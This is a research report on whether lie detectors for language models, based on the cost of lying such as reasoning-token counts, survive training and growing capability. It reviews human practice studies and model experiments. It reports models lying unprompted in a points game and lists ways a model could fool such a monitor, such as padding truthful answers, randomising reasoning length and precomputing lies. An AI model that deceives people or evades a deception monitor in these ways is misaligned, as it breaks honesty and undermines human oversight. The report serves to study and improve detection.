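# Whether deception detectors based on the cost of lying survive training and growing capability

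## What a cost-based detector measures, and the argument that it will fail

A lie detector for a language model estimates whether an answer is a lie, using the answer itself or a record of how the model produced it. Researchers want one because people increasingly rely on model statements they cannot check. Most detectors examine content, either the words a model wrote or the information in its internal state. A smaller group looks for extra work, based on the idea from psychology that lying takes more work than telling the truth. The main objection to this second group is that training, or greater capability alone, could produce models that lie as easily as they tell the truth.

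### Lies and errors

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes his comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. Someone who repeats a falsehood they believe is mistaken but not lying.

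In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker represents as false and makes in order to be believed. The definition uses "represents" rather than "believes" because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dispute by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure to lie, and counts a lie when its statement differs from that belief. An inaccuracy is a belief that differs from the facts. More accurate models are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

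A detector that looks for extra work can at best catch lies, and catching errors requires another method. A model that has absorbed a falsehood should produce it the same way it produces a truth, so there is no reason to expect an error to take more work.

Intention is harder to establish than belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model told to play a deceptive character may have no intention of misleading anyone. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably carrying out a conditioned response and not trying to make Alice believe anything. Many experiments use instructed or trained falsehoods like these, which meet the first half of the definition (a statement the model represents as false) more clearly than the second.

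### Models, training and the kinds of detector

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass, in which a stack of layers transforms the text so far, represented as numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what the layers do to any text. The intermediate values the layers compute for a given text are the model's activations on that text.

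Training is the process of adjusting the weights. It usually begins with predicting existing text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

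average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference),

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β the model keeps most of its old habits. With a low one it can drift a long way in search of reward, including towards ways of scoring well that its developers did not want.

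Some detectors use only what a model says. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) follow a suspect answer with a fixed set of unrelated questions and classify the model as lying or truthful from its replies. The method works even when some of the questions are in an invented language and have no right answer. Other detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to predict whether it is lying. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring from outside has structural limits and that reading internal representations is more promising. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection competition among 19 teams, notes that the field is very new.

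A cost-based detector is a rule that flags an answer as a possible lie when its cost signal is unusually high. The cost signal is a measurable quantity taken to reflect how much work went into the answer. The detector ignores what the answer or the reasoning says. The cost gap is the average cost of lying minus the average cost of answering the same questions truthfully. In people, this gap is called the lie effect, and it appears as slower and less accurate responses when they lie. The usual explanation is that a liar has to recall the truth and hold it back, whereas a truthful speaker only has to recall it.

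Three cost signals are plausible for language models:

- **Reasoning tokens** are the units of text a model writes while working towards its answer, before giving it. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, found that three models wrote more of them, on average, when told to lie than when told to tell the truth.
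- **Response time** serves as a stand-in for the token count, because every further token needs another forward pass, though network delays blur it when the model runs on someone else's servers.
- **Internal computation before the answer** is the work done inside the forward passes, which Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie*, located for instructed lies at the formatting markers that separate a question from the model's reply.

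Internal computation is the hardest of these to turn into a number. A standard model performs the same amount of arithmetic in a forward pass over any text of a given length, so a lie cannot make the pass longer, but the model can use that computation differently. Huan and colleagues switched off components at the formatting markers and found that a model instructed to lie often went back to telling the truth, while truthful answers did not depend on the markers in the same way. This is evidence that lying involves an additional step, but it does not yet provide a measure of cost that can be compared across answers.

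A token count is practical to use because it requires no access to weights or activations and does not depend on the reasoning text being readable or sincere. Morales and colleagues note that OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning from outside users but reports exactly how many reasoning tokens each answer took.

### Why the gap alone is not enough

Suppose that the costs of truthful answers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that the costs of lies follow another with a higher mean, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. Write Δ for the cost gap. The separation between the curves, in units of their spread, is

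d′ = Δ / σ.

The standard summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random truth; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It follows from d′ in two steps. Take the cost of a random lie and subtract the cost of a random truth. The result is again normally distributed, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The detector ranks the pair correctly when this difference is positive, and the probability of that is

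AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The same assumptions give the share of lies a detector catches once its operator has decided how many false alarms to put up with.

| d′ | AUROC | Lies flagged if 5% of truthful answers are flagged too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% |

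How well the detector separates lies from truthful answers depends on the size of the gap between them relative to the noise. If a model spends 400 reasoning tokens on a typical truthful answer and 500 on a typical lie, with a standard deviation of 100, then d′ is 1. If a more varied mix of questions raises the standard deviation to 200, d′ drops to 0.5, even though lies still take 100 extra tokens. A gap of only 50 tokens gives a d′ of 2 if the questions are so uniform that the standard deviation is 25.

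This is why an experiment can find a large, statistically significant cost gap without finding a good detector. An experimenter can ask a model the same question under instructions to lie and to tell the truth, which cancels out the question's difficulty. Someone monitoring a deployed model sees only one answer and has no truthful answer to the same question for comparison, so differences in difficulty add noise. More data will make the estimate of the average gap more precise but will not change d′. Morales and colleagues state that their result concerns averages over groups of answers, and that nobody has yet tested whether the token count can identify individual lies.

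Reasoning-token counts have a long tail of very high values, so a normal distribution fits their logarithms better than the raw counts. Taking logarithms doesn't change the AUROC, because it preserves the order in which the detector ranks answers, and the AUROC depends only on that order. Unequal spreads matter more. If the costs of lies and truths have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, the AUROC becomes Φ(Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), and no single d′ describes the detector at every cut-off.

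### The argument in five premises

The case against cost-based detectors runs as follows.

1. Lying now costs models extra: on the same questions, the cost signal is higher on average when a model lies.
2. Practice removes such costs, as it is said to do for people who rehearse a lie or lie habitually.
3. Training against the signal supplies that practice.
4. Growth in capability lowers the cost of lying even without such training.
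5. A detector with no gap to read is useless for oversight, that is, for the checks by which people keep a model's conduct under control.

The conclusion is that cost-based detectors will fail on heavily trained or highly capable models, the ones that most need watching. Either premise 3 or premise 4 alone is enough to support this conclusion, provided the effect it describes completely removes the difference in cost between lying and telling the truth.

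The optimization pressure in premise 3 is any training or selection that favours models on which a signal reads low, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a company that rewards short reasoning to save money puts pressure on the token count, even without having lie detection in mind. The worry is that such pressure will produce cheap lies, which take the model little or no more work than telling the truth. A precomputed lie is a cheap lie whose content the model worked out earlier and recalls when it tells the lie. Smith and colleagues describe the limiting case, a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, some of them deceptive. Looking up a deceptive answer in the table takes no more work than looking up an honest one.

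What evidence would count against each premise?

Premise 1 fails if careful comparisons show no cost gap, or show one caused by something other than lying. Morales and colleagues raise the second possibility. Their models may have spent the extra tokens working out what it means to play a liar, or reconciling the instruction with their training to be honest, and a model lying for reasons of its own might need to do neither. Refuting premise 1 would not help defend the detectors, because it would mean they never had a signal. Both defenders and critics therefore need the premise to be true.

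Evidence that people who practise lying at length still take longer to lie than to tell the truth would count against premise 2. The premise as stated would be contradicted if the gap shrank but levelled off before closing, or if it closed for rehearsed answers but reopened at the next unexpected question. Human evidence may tell us little about models, however, because adjusting weights is not much like rehearsing a story. Premise 3 could hold for models even if premise 2 were false of people.

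Premise 3 would be doubtful if models trained to keep the signal low still showed a gap when they lied, or if they stopped lying, which is what a developer hopes for. A model might instead learn evasion, meaning that it still deceives but the detector no longer flags it. It could do this without its lies becoming less costly, by padding its truthful answers until they cost as much as its lies, varying its reasoning length at random and so raising σ, or moving the work to where the signal does not measure it. A fall in the AUROC alone does not show whether the model did one of these things or its lies became less costly, and only the latter would support the form of the premise that mentions practice. A developer can also try to keep a detector held out, meaning that its verdicts are never used to train or select the model it monitors. Premise 3 then applies only if pressure on the signal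 comes from another source, such as a reward for brevity.

A test of premise 4 would compare weaker and stronger models that nobody has trained against the signal. We might expect d′ to decline because, as Smith and colleagues observe, models can do more and more thinking within one forward pass, so work that once needed written reasoning may come to need none. The premise would be false if d′ held steady or rose from weaker models to stronger ones on the same questions and the same kinds of lie. The comparison needs the same kinds of lie because a stronger model may also attempt more elaborate ones, which could keep d′ high even if simple lies had become easier for the model to produce.

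Read strictly, Premise 5 is almost a matter of arithmetic. With equal spreads, no gap means an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The step from a smaller gap to no gap is open to challenge. As a claim about oversight, the premise would be wrong if the gap survived for the most damaging lies, if an overseer could widen it by choosing what to ask, or if a weak signal caught lies that better detectors missed.

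## Whether practice makes lying cost-free for people

Premise 2, that practice removes the cost of lying, comes from research on people. Jarrett (2013) gave the popular version in *Lying becomes automatic with practice*, which described a single experiment for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. Researchers sometimes state the premise just as broadly. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (2019) cites earlier work as showing that simply practising lying makes later lying easier.

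The claim that practice makes lying cost-free could mean three things. Lying might become easier only while someone is lying often, then become as hard as before (a temporary effect). The effect might last, but only for the lies the person has practised (an item-specific effect). Or practice might make every later lie easier, including lies about new subjects (a general effect). Only a general effect would leave a cost-based detector with nothing to detect. An item-specific effect would make it miss rehearsed lies, but it could still catch others.

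### The Sheffield lie test

Much of the evidence on practice comes from the Sheffield lie test. A yes/no question, such as "Did you drink water?", appears on a computer screen with the labels YES and NO on either side. Participants answer truthfully if the labels are one colour, say blue, and lie if they are another, say yellow. The computer records which key they press and how long they take. Each question can appear with either colour, so researchers can compare true and false answers to the same question. An error is a truthful answer when the participant was supposed to lie, or the reverse.

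*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies that used the Sheffield test or other computerised tasks, with 3,307 participants. Lies took 115 milliseconds (ms) longer than truthful answers on average, and 180 ms longer in the Sheffield test. None of the studies found that lies were significantly faster. After correction for publication bias, the standardised effect was d = 1.05, which is large by the usual conventions.

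Suchotzki and colleagues calculated this d by dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the gap across people, so it differs from the d′ that determines how well a detector works. Someone who is slow to lie is usually slow to tell the truth as well (for most of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.88), so the gap varies much less from person to person than response times do. With that correlation, and equal spreads for lies and truths, a d of 1.05 is a gap of only about half a standard deviation of people's response times. Even that figure uses averages over at least 20 answers of each kind, and a single answer is noisier. Two older meta-analyses had found almost no gap in interviews, where researchers often timed answers with a stopwatch.

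### Practised questions and other questions

Verschuere and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who had to lie on 75% of trials showed almost no lie effect, while people who had to lie on 25% showed a larger one than usual. They measured the effect only while the mix of lies and truths was unequal, so they could not tell whether the change would last.

*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) added measurements before and after training. It analysed results from 42 students at Ghent University, 14 in each of three groups. Each student completed 24 warm-up trials, a baseline of 180, a training phase of 540 and a final test of 180. In the baseline and the final test, everyone lied on half of the questions. During training, the frequent-lie group lied on 75% of them, the control group on 50% and the frequent-truth group on 25%. Nobody told the participants about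 the change. Extra trials showed only the word "yes" or "no", which participants had to answer literally whatever the colour, so that they could not get through the task by mentally swapping the keys.

The researchers divided the questions into test questions and practised questions. All three groups lied half the time about the test questions in every phase. During training, the frequent-lie group always lied about the practised questions, while the frequent-truth group always answered them truthfully. Each practised question came up about six times in the training phase.

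This design can separate the three kinds of saving. A temporary saving would appear on the test questions during training and then disappear. An item-specific saving would remain afterwards on the practised questions only. A general saving would remain on both sets. The table gives the lie effect in milliseconds. It omits the practised questions during training because two of the groups gave only one kind of answer to them.

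| Group | Test questions: before | during | after | Practised questions: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-lie | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| Control | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| Frequent-truth | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

On the test questions, the frequent-lie group's gap fell from 222 ms to 53 ms during training, then rose again to 180 ms. At baseline this group made 4.6 percentage points more errors when lying than when telling the truth. That difference shrank to 0.6 points during training and rose to 4.8 points afterwards. In the final test the three groups no longer differed significantly on these questions in speed or accuracy.

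On the practised questions, by contrast, the gap in the final test was 24 ms in the frequent-lie group and 269 ms in the frequent-truth group, with everyone again lying half the time. Van Bockstaele and colleagues concluded that the training had a lasting effect only on the questions used for it and had not changed people's general tendency to have the truth ready first.

That is good evidence that telling a few hundred lies does not make lying easier in general. The evidence that practised lies had become as easy as telling the truth is weaker than the 24 ms figure suggests. The frequent-lie group already had the smallest gap on these questions before training, 111 ms. By the end, its gap was 245 ms smaller than the frequent-truth group's. Of that difference, 78 ms had been there from the start, 87 ms came from the fall in the frequent-lie group's gap, and 80 ms came from the frequent-truth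 group finding it harder to lie about questions it had kept answering truthfully. The changes between baseline and final test did not differ significantly between the groups for response times (p = 0.11), but they did for errors.

The control group's results show how noisy the measurements are. Its members lied half the time about both sets of questions throughout, so nothing in their training distinguished one set from the other. Yet their gap fell by 95 ms on the practised questions, more than the frequent-lie group's did, and rose by 23 ms on the test questions. Standard deviations were also large. The figure of 24 ms had a standard deviation of 296 ms, which with 14 people gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −150 to 195 ms. That range includes both no gap and a gap of normal size.

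### Two earlier studies that found no saving

Two studies from 2005 had found that practice removed little of the extra effort that lying takes. In the first, *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes* (Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu, 2005), participants memorised a list of words and then said whether each word they saw was old or new, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain as well as behaviour. People got faster at lying with practice, but the difference between lies and truths remained. The researchers thought that even thousands of practice trials would probably not remove it entirely.

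In the second study, *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time in Deception* (Vendemia, Buzan and Green, 2005), participants responded truthfully or deceptively to sentences about themselves in three sessions. Lies took longer than truthful responses, and the difference in response time stayed constant with practice. Van Bockstaele and colleagues point out that the difference in errors did shrink.

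They also reply that neither study gave people consistent practice at lying. Johnson and colleagues had the same participants alternate between blocks of lies and blocks of truthful answers, so each kind of block may have undone the effect of the other. Vendemia and colleagues had everyone lie half the time, as the control group did in the 2012 experiment.

This is a fair objection to the claim that practice can never reduce the gap, but accepting it also narrows the claim that practice does reduce it. Participants in the 2005 studies practised both lying and telling the truth, and if both get faster, the gap between them need not close. Most liars outside a laboratory also practise both, because they still answer most questions truthfully. Under these conditions, the gap would close only if practice sped up lying more than telling the truth, and the 2005 response times show no sign of this.

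### Why lying gets easier while people do a lot of it

The temporary reduction in the extra time lying takes may have little to do with skill at lying. When people alternate between two tasks, they are slower just after a switch. Someone who lies on three trials out of four has usually just lied, so truthful answers usually involve a switch and are slowed more often than lies. Another possibility is goal neglect, in which people lose track of an instruction they seldom have to follow. A participant who usually lies may briefly forget that some questions require a truthful answer.

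In *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) tested both explanations. In their first experiment, with 121 students, they measured the lie effect only in stretches where lies and truthful answers strictly alternated, so that every group switched equally often. Frequent lying no longer reduced the response-time gap, which was 88 ms in the frequent-lie group, 95 ms in the control group and 57 ms in the frequent-truth group, with no significant difference between groups. Errors still showed the expected pattern, with lying adding 1.5 percentage points to the error rate in the frequent-lie group and 7.2 points in the frequent-truth group. Switching therefore accounts for part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

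The second experiment, with 68 students, tested goal neglect. Before half of the questions, the word LIE or TRUTH appeared for one second and told participants what they would have to do next. Without this warning, the gap was 16 ms in the frequent-lie group, 197 ms in the control group and 311 ms in the frequent-truth group. With it, the gaps were 166, 161 and 126 ms. One second of warning was enough to bring back the cost that frequent lying had seemed to remove. (It also gave people time to prepare for a switch, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the two explanations.)

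In the frequent-lie group, the gap between lies and truthful answers nearly closed without a warning because participants had become slow to tell the truth. Their truthful answers took an average of 1,590 ms without a warning and 1,432 ms with one. Their lies took about the same time either way, averaging 1,607 ms without a warning and 1,598 ms with one.

This matters because a detector compares an answer with some standard for truthful answers. If that standard came from people in ordinary conditions, the frequent-lie group's lies might still stand out as slow. Without a warning, the control group's truthful answers took 1,508 ms, about 100 ms less than the frequent-lie group's lies. That difference is half the gap between the control group's own lies and truthful answers, though the comparison is rough because each group had just over 20 people.

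### Rehearsing a few lies in order to be fast

The experiment that Jarrett reported gives the strongest evidence that practice can close the gap between lying and telling the truth. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, had 48 participants conceal their identity. Six items appeared repeatedly on a screen: the participant's own name, birth date and hometown, and a name, a date and a town with no personal meaning. Participants sorted the items truthfully into "self" and "other" in one block of trials, and swapped the two categories in another, as if they were somebody else.

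Everyone then did the task a second time, after one of three preparations. A control group spent 15 minutes on an unrelated visual task, and its lie effect did not change. An instruction group saw its own results, heard that slow and inaccurate answers could give a liar away, and was told to lie faster and more accurately. Its gap fell from 112 ms to 63 ms without any practice. A training group received the same instruction and then 360 trials of practice at lying. Its gap fell from 109 ms to 16 ms, which was not significantly different from zero.

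These figures are more precise than those from the Sheffield tests. With 16 people in the training group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −7 to 39 ms, so the training removed most or all of the original gap. The trained participants' lies had become faster. They do not seem to have slowed their truthful answers, which took 505 ms, close to the instruction group's 497 ms. Hu and colleagues call their sample relatively small and ask for a replication with more people.

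The experiment cannot show that practice makes lying easier in general, because participants practised on the same six items that the researchers later tested. They saw each item 45 times across three training blocks. By the end, they may have learned by rote to press "other" when they saw their own hometown. Nobody checked whether they would also have been quicker to lie about their employer or their school. Participants trained this way have something like a precomputed lie for each item, so the result is weak evidence about how hard it would be for them to make up a new one.

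About two fifths of the cost also disappeared as soon as participants learned what the researchers were measuring and tried to do better. Hu and colleagues think that repeating a task does little unless people intend to improve, and suggest this as one reason why Johnson and colleagues found no reduction. If they are right, practice reduces the cost fastest when the liar knows which signal to lower. Premise 3 is a similar claim about models.

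### A possible general saving

If lying is harder than telling the truth largely because people must hold back a truthful answer, getting better at holding back automatic responses of any kind might make all lies easier. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) tested this with a training task that involved no lying. Sixty-four students at the University of Bologna judged simple sentences, such as "Bees produce ricotta", truthfully or falsely according to a cue. Between two sessions of this task, one group of 16 did 150 trials in which a square appeared on one side of the screen and they pressed the key on the opposite side. The second group pressed the key on the same side, the third responded to the square's colour, and the fourth rested for five minutes.

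The lie effect fell significantly in the group that pressed the opposite key, from 584 ms to 392 ms. It also fell in the other groups, by 67, 139 and 121 ms, but none of these changes was significant on its own. Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that practice at overriding an automatic response carries over to lying, and that repeating the lying task is not enough.

The evidence for this is thin. A significant fall of 192 ms in one group and a non-significant fall of 139 ms in another do not show that the two groups differ. The researchers fitted two statistical models. The simpler one showed a significant interaction between training, session and lying, but the fuller one showed no significant interaction. They preferred the simpler model because it fitted about as well with fewer terms. Taken at face value, the result is a general reduction in the extra time that lying takes, but training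 removed only a third of that gap and left lies nearly 400 ms slower than truthful answers. The second session also followed too soon after the training to show whether the reduction lasts.

### Beating the test without making lies cheaper

Suchotzki and colleagues could not settle in their meta-analysis whether practice makes lying easier, and they called earlier findings inconclusive. If repetition alone made lying easier, we might expect studies with more trials to find smaller lie effects. They did not, but more trials also make measurements more reliable, and the two influences could cancel out. Only two studies had participants lie more often than they told the truth, too few to analyse separately.

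In the meta-analysis, telling participants to lie as convincingly as possible was associated with a smaller lie effect, but the effect stayed large. A separate analysis covered 17 studies in which researchers had explained how the test worked or how to defeat it. The average effect in these was only d = 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.43). Over half of the 17 used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, in which people sort statements about their own past alongside statements that are plainly true or false. This test produces smaller effects to begin with and may be easier to fake, so the average may overstate how vulnerable other tests are.

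One trick researchers taught was to slow down when telling the truth. This closes the gap between truthful answers and lies without making lying any easier, as when a model pads its truthful answers, and it needs very little practice. People who know what a cost-based test measures can therefore defeat it more easily than premise 2 suggests, and by a different method.

### Which version the evidence supports

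The temporary narrowing of the response-time gap between lies and truthful answers has appeared in several experiments, but it is of limited use to a liar. It arises when lies greatly outnumber truthful answers, it shrinks or disappears when people get a moment's warning of what they have to do, and it comes at least partly from slower truthful answers. When someone lies rarely, which is more ordinary, the gap widens. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that interrogators could use this by adding many questions whose answers they can check, so that a suspect has to keep telling the truth.

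The best-supported lasting effect of practice is that lying becomes easier on the specific questions practised. The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that rehearsal can bring the extra effort of a few simple lies close to zero, and the 2012 Sheffield experiment found the lasting difference only on the questions people had practised. Both used small groups and one-key answers. Real liars often have to make up a story as well as hold back the truth, so rehearsal might save them more effort than these tasks can show. That saving would still apply only to the rehearsed story, and an unexpected question could bring the effort back.

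There is little evidence that practice makes lying easier in general. The 2012 experiment looked for this effect on the test questions and did not find it, and the transfer study found at most a partial reduction in difficulty. These results don't rule out a general effect after years of lying. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that lying might have become automatic for pathological liars, but they did not test any. Only four of the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis involved clinical or forensic groups, and the training in these experiments amounted to a few hundred trials in a single sitting or, in Vendemia and colleagues' case, three sessions. The experiments therefore test the part of premise 2 about rehearsing a lie much better than the part about lying habitually.

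Premise 2 is too strong. The human evidence supports the narrower claim that rehearsing a particular lie can remove most of its measurable cost but leaves the cost of lying about something new largely intact.

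## What extra cost lying has shown in language models

Practice can make lying easier for a model only if lying takes extra effort to begin with, which is Premise 1. The most direct evidence comes from one study, published in October 2026. The source of the extra effort matters as much as its size, because a change in training could remove some sources and leave others in place.

### Token counts when models play a liar

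Morales and colleagues gave 210 four-option multiple-choice questions to three models that reason before they answer (Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B). Analytic questions gave a rule and asked how it applied to a case. Descriptive questions asked about the state of the world, such as how most people define fraud, and normative questions asked what someone ought to do.

A system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, told the model to play a truth-teller, who always says what is true, a liar, who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter", who speaks without regard for the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt inspired the third role, which I'll call the indifferent role. The user's message then told the model to think step by step and output a single letter. The final data contained 31,500 answers.

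The three models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to tell the truth, and a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time when told to lie. After excluding responses that didn't follow the instructions, the researchers found that all three models used the fewest reasoning tokens when telling the truth.

| Model | Tokens saved by truthful answers, compared with lies | Compared with indifferent answers | Indifferent answers that were correct |
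|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% | 51.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% | 75.3% | 41.2% |

Put the other way round, a typical lie took 1.1 times as many tokens as a typical truthful answer in Gemma, 2.0 times as many in GPT-OSS and 3.1 times as many in Qwen. (These are ratios of geometric means, which a few very long answers distort less than they would ordinary averages.)

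The 10.3% figure for Gemma understates the gap because it covers only the answers where Gemma wrote out its reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller but on only 5.8% as a liar. A detector that checked only whether Gemma had reasoned at all would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.61 on these questions, slightly better than guessing.

The same correction applies to Gemma's one null result. Gemma's lies were 22.7% longer than its truthful answers on analytic questions and 11.3% longer on normative ones, but the 1.6% difference on descriptive questions was not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues suggest that descriptive questions took too few steps of inference for a difference in length to appear. Still, the odds that Gemma reasoned at all on these questions were about ten times higher when it lied. A detector that used only the length of existing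 reasoning would have missed this difference.

How well such length gaps could identify individual lies depends on how much token counts vary between answers. Suppose the natural logarithms of the counts had a standard deviation of 0.5 for both lies and truths, so that about two thirds of answers fell between 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical length. The AUROC would then be 0.56 for Gemma, 0.84 for GPT-OSS and 0.95 for Qwen. Under this illustrative assumption, answer length would be a nearly useless lie detector for Gemma but a good one for Qwen, even though both were tested in the same experiment.

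### Four explanations for the extra tokens

Morales and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap, and illustrate each with passages from the models' reasoning.

One explanation is that a liar has to suppress the truth. GPT-OSS would identify the correct option, rule it out because a liar could not choose it, and then consider the others. This resembles the usual account of the lie effect in people.

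Lying also takes extra work because a liar has to choose among falsehoods. Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a truth-teller could stop at the correct answer, while a liar still had to decide which wrong one to give. Gemma sometimes ranked the wrong options before picking one, and Qwen assessed which would sound most plausible. Part of this extra work comes from the test's format, since a yes/no question has only one false answer and leaves a liar nothing to choose.

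The models might also have used the extra tokens to work out the role. Qwen's reasoning included questions about whether playing a liar meant choosing a false option or something else. Some models checked their final choice against the role before giving it. The truth-teller's role needed little interpretation because it matched what these models normally do.

Finally, developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an instruction to lie conflicts with that training. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included the idea that the instruction might be a test of whether it would break its safety guidelines. If this explanation is right, the tokens measure how hard it is for the model to depart from a trained habit.

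Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the passages are anecdotes. They did not count how often each kind of reasoning appeared or how many tokens it used, so we can't tell from the traces how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

The indifferent role offers better evidence. It cost about as much as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29.4% more in Qwen. The researchers had expected it to cost the least of the three roles, because someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out or suppress it.

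GPT-OSS gives the most informative result. In the indifferent role it answered correctly 76.1% of the time, yet it used about twice as many tokens as in the truth-teller role. If its correct answers had been as short as a truth-teller's, its wrong answers would have had to be roughly 20 times as long to reach that average. It is much more likely that many of its correct answers were long too. A large part of GPT-OSS's extra token use therefore seems to come from the unusual role, whether or not the answer is false.

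This doesn't rule out a separate cost of lying that happens to be about the same size. The indifferent role was a poor control because it told the models to disregard the truth while the user's message told them to think carefully, and the models devoted some of their reasoning to that contradiction. Gemma's result is also hard to interpret because it was correct only 11.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random choice. It seems to have treated indifference as another kind of lying.

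A better control would be to ask the model for a wrong answer without any pretence, for example by having it pick an incorrect option to illustrate a common mistake. The model would still have to find the right answer, avoid it and choose a wrong one, but it would have no reason to deliberate about dishonesty. If this took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens would come from giving wrong answers in general. A detector based on them would flag a lot of harmless work, such as writing fiction or quiz questions.

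### Lies that nobody asked for

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2026) studied a case closer to that of a model that lies for its own reasons and so does not have to interpret a role. In the study, 18 models played simple games for points against another player. In the main game, each player chose A or B. The model scored 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player scored 20 if they differed. The model chose first, in secret, and then sent the other player a message. The instructions did not mention deception, but a model that had chosen A could gain by claiming to have chosen B, if the other player believed it.

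All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly less often when the other player had already chosen, at which point a false message could not affect the result. This pattern fits the second half of the definition of a lie, that the speaker makes the statement in order to be believed, better than a role-played falsehood does. (Taylor and Bergen themselves make no claim about the models' intentions.)

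Four of the 18 were reasoning models, and Taylor and Bergen examined the text they wrote before answering. All four wrote significantly more words on trials where they then misreported their choice. After adjusting for length, Taylor and Bergen found only mixed evidence that words such as "mislead" or "trick" appeared more often before a false message.

This result helps narrow down the explanations for the gap. No prompt told the models to play a liar, so the extra words cannot come from working out that role. The models also had only one false choice to report, so the extra words cannot come from choosing among several falsehoods. Conflict with honesty training remains a possible explanation, and Taylor and Bergen suggest that training models to be honest may work against training them to reason towards a goal.

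Longer reasoning may instead have led to the lying, because models that reasoned for longer noticed that a false message would benefit them. The comparison cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not assign which trials would end in a lie. They also added this analysis after seeing the results, although they had registered their main hypotheses in advance. The gap in reasoning length appeared without an instruction to lie, which is encouraging for cost-based detection. But if reasoning leads to lying, the gap measures the work of deciding to lie, and a model that had already settled on a policy of lying would not need to repeat that work.

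The direction of the gap also depends on which tokens are counted. *Finding Deception in Language Models*, a round-up of hackathon entries, describes a 2024 project in which Siddharth and Rakesh Bakkireddy tried to detect deception in GPT-3.5-turbo from its response metadata. Morales and colleagues report that deceptive outputs had fewer tokens than truthful ones.

GPT-3.5-turbo is not a reasoning model, so these tokens were part of the answer. A lie may be shorter than the truth because the liar gives less detail. The October 2026 experiment avoided this problem by restricting every answer to one letter. A monitor that counted all the tokens in a response, or timed the whole response, would combine the length of the reasoning with the length of the answer, so a short lie could offset the extra reasoning behind it.

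### Work inside a forward pass

Huan and colleagues looked for the cost of lying in a model that wrote no reasoning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions and told it to answer in one word, sometimes adding an instruction to lie. The model could easily lie in one word. A model can therefore tell simple lies without writing reasoning tokens, and any extra work those lies involve must happen inside the forward passes.

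The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal state at a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, as though that layer were the last. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the late layers predicted the correct answer, Canberra, with high confidence at the question mark. At the formatting markers after the question, they predicted false answers such as Sydney and Perth, with less confidence. The model's final answer was Melbourne.

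That sequence resembles a person recalling the truth and then replacing it, but the model also predicted its answer early when it told the truth, so early prediction alone is not a sign of lying. Lying and truth-telling did differ in the experiment described earlier, where switching off components at the formatting markers often restored the truth but affected truthful answers much less.

Those components were the MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. The researchers disabled them five layers at a time, averaged the results over 200 prompts, and found that those in roughly the first 15 of the model's 32 layers mattered most for lying.

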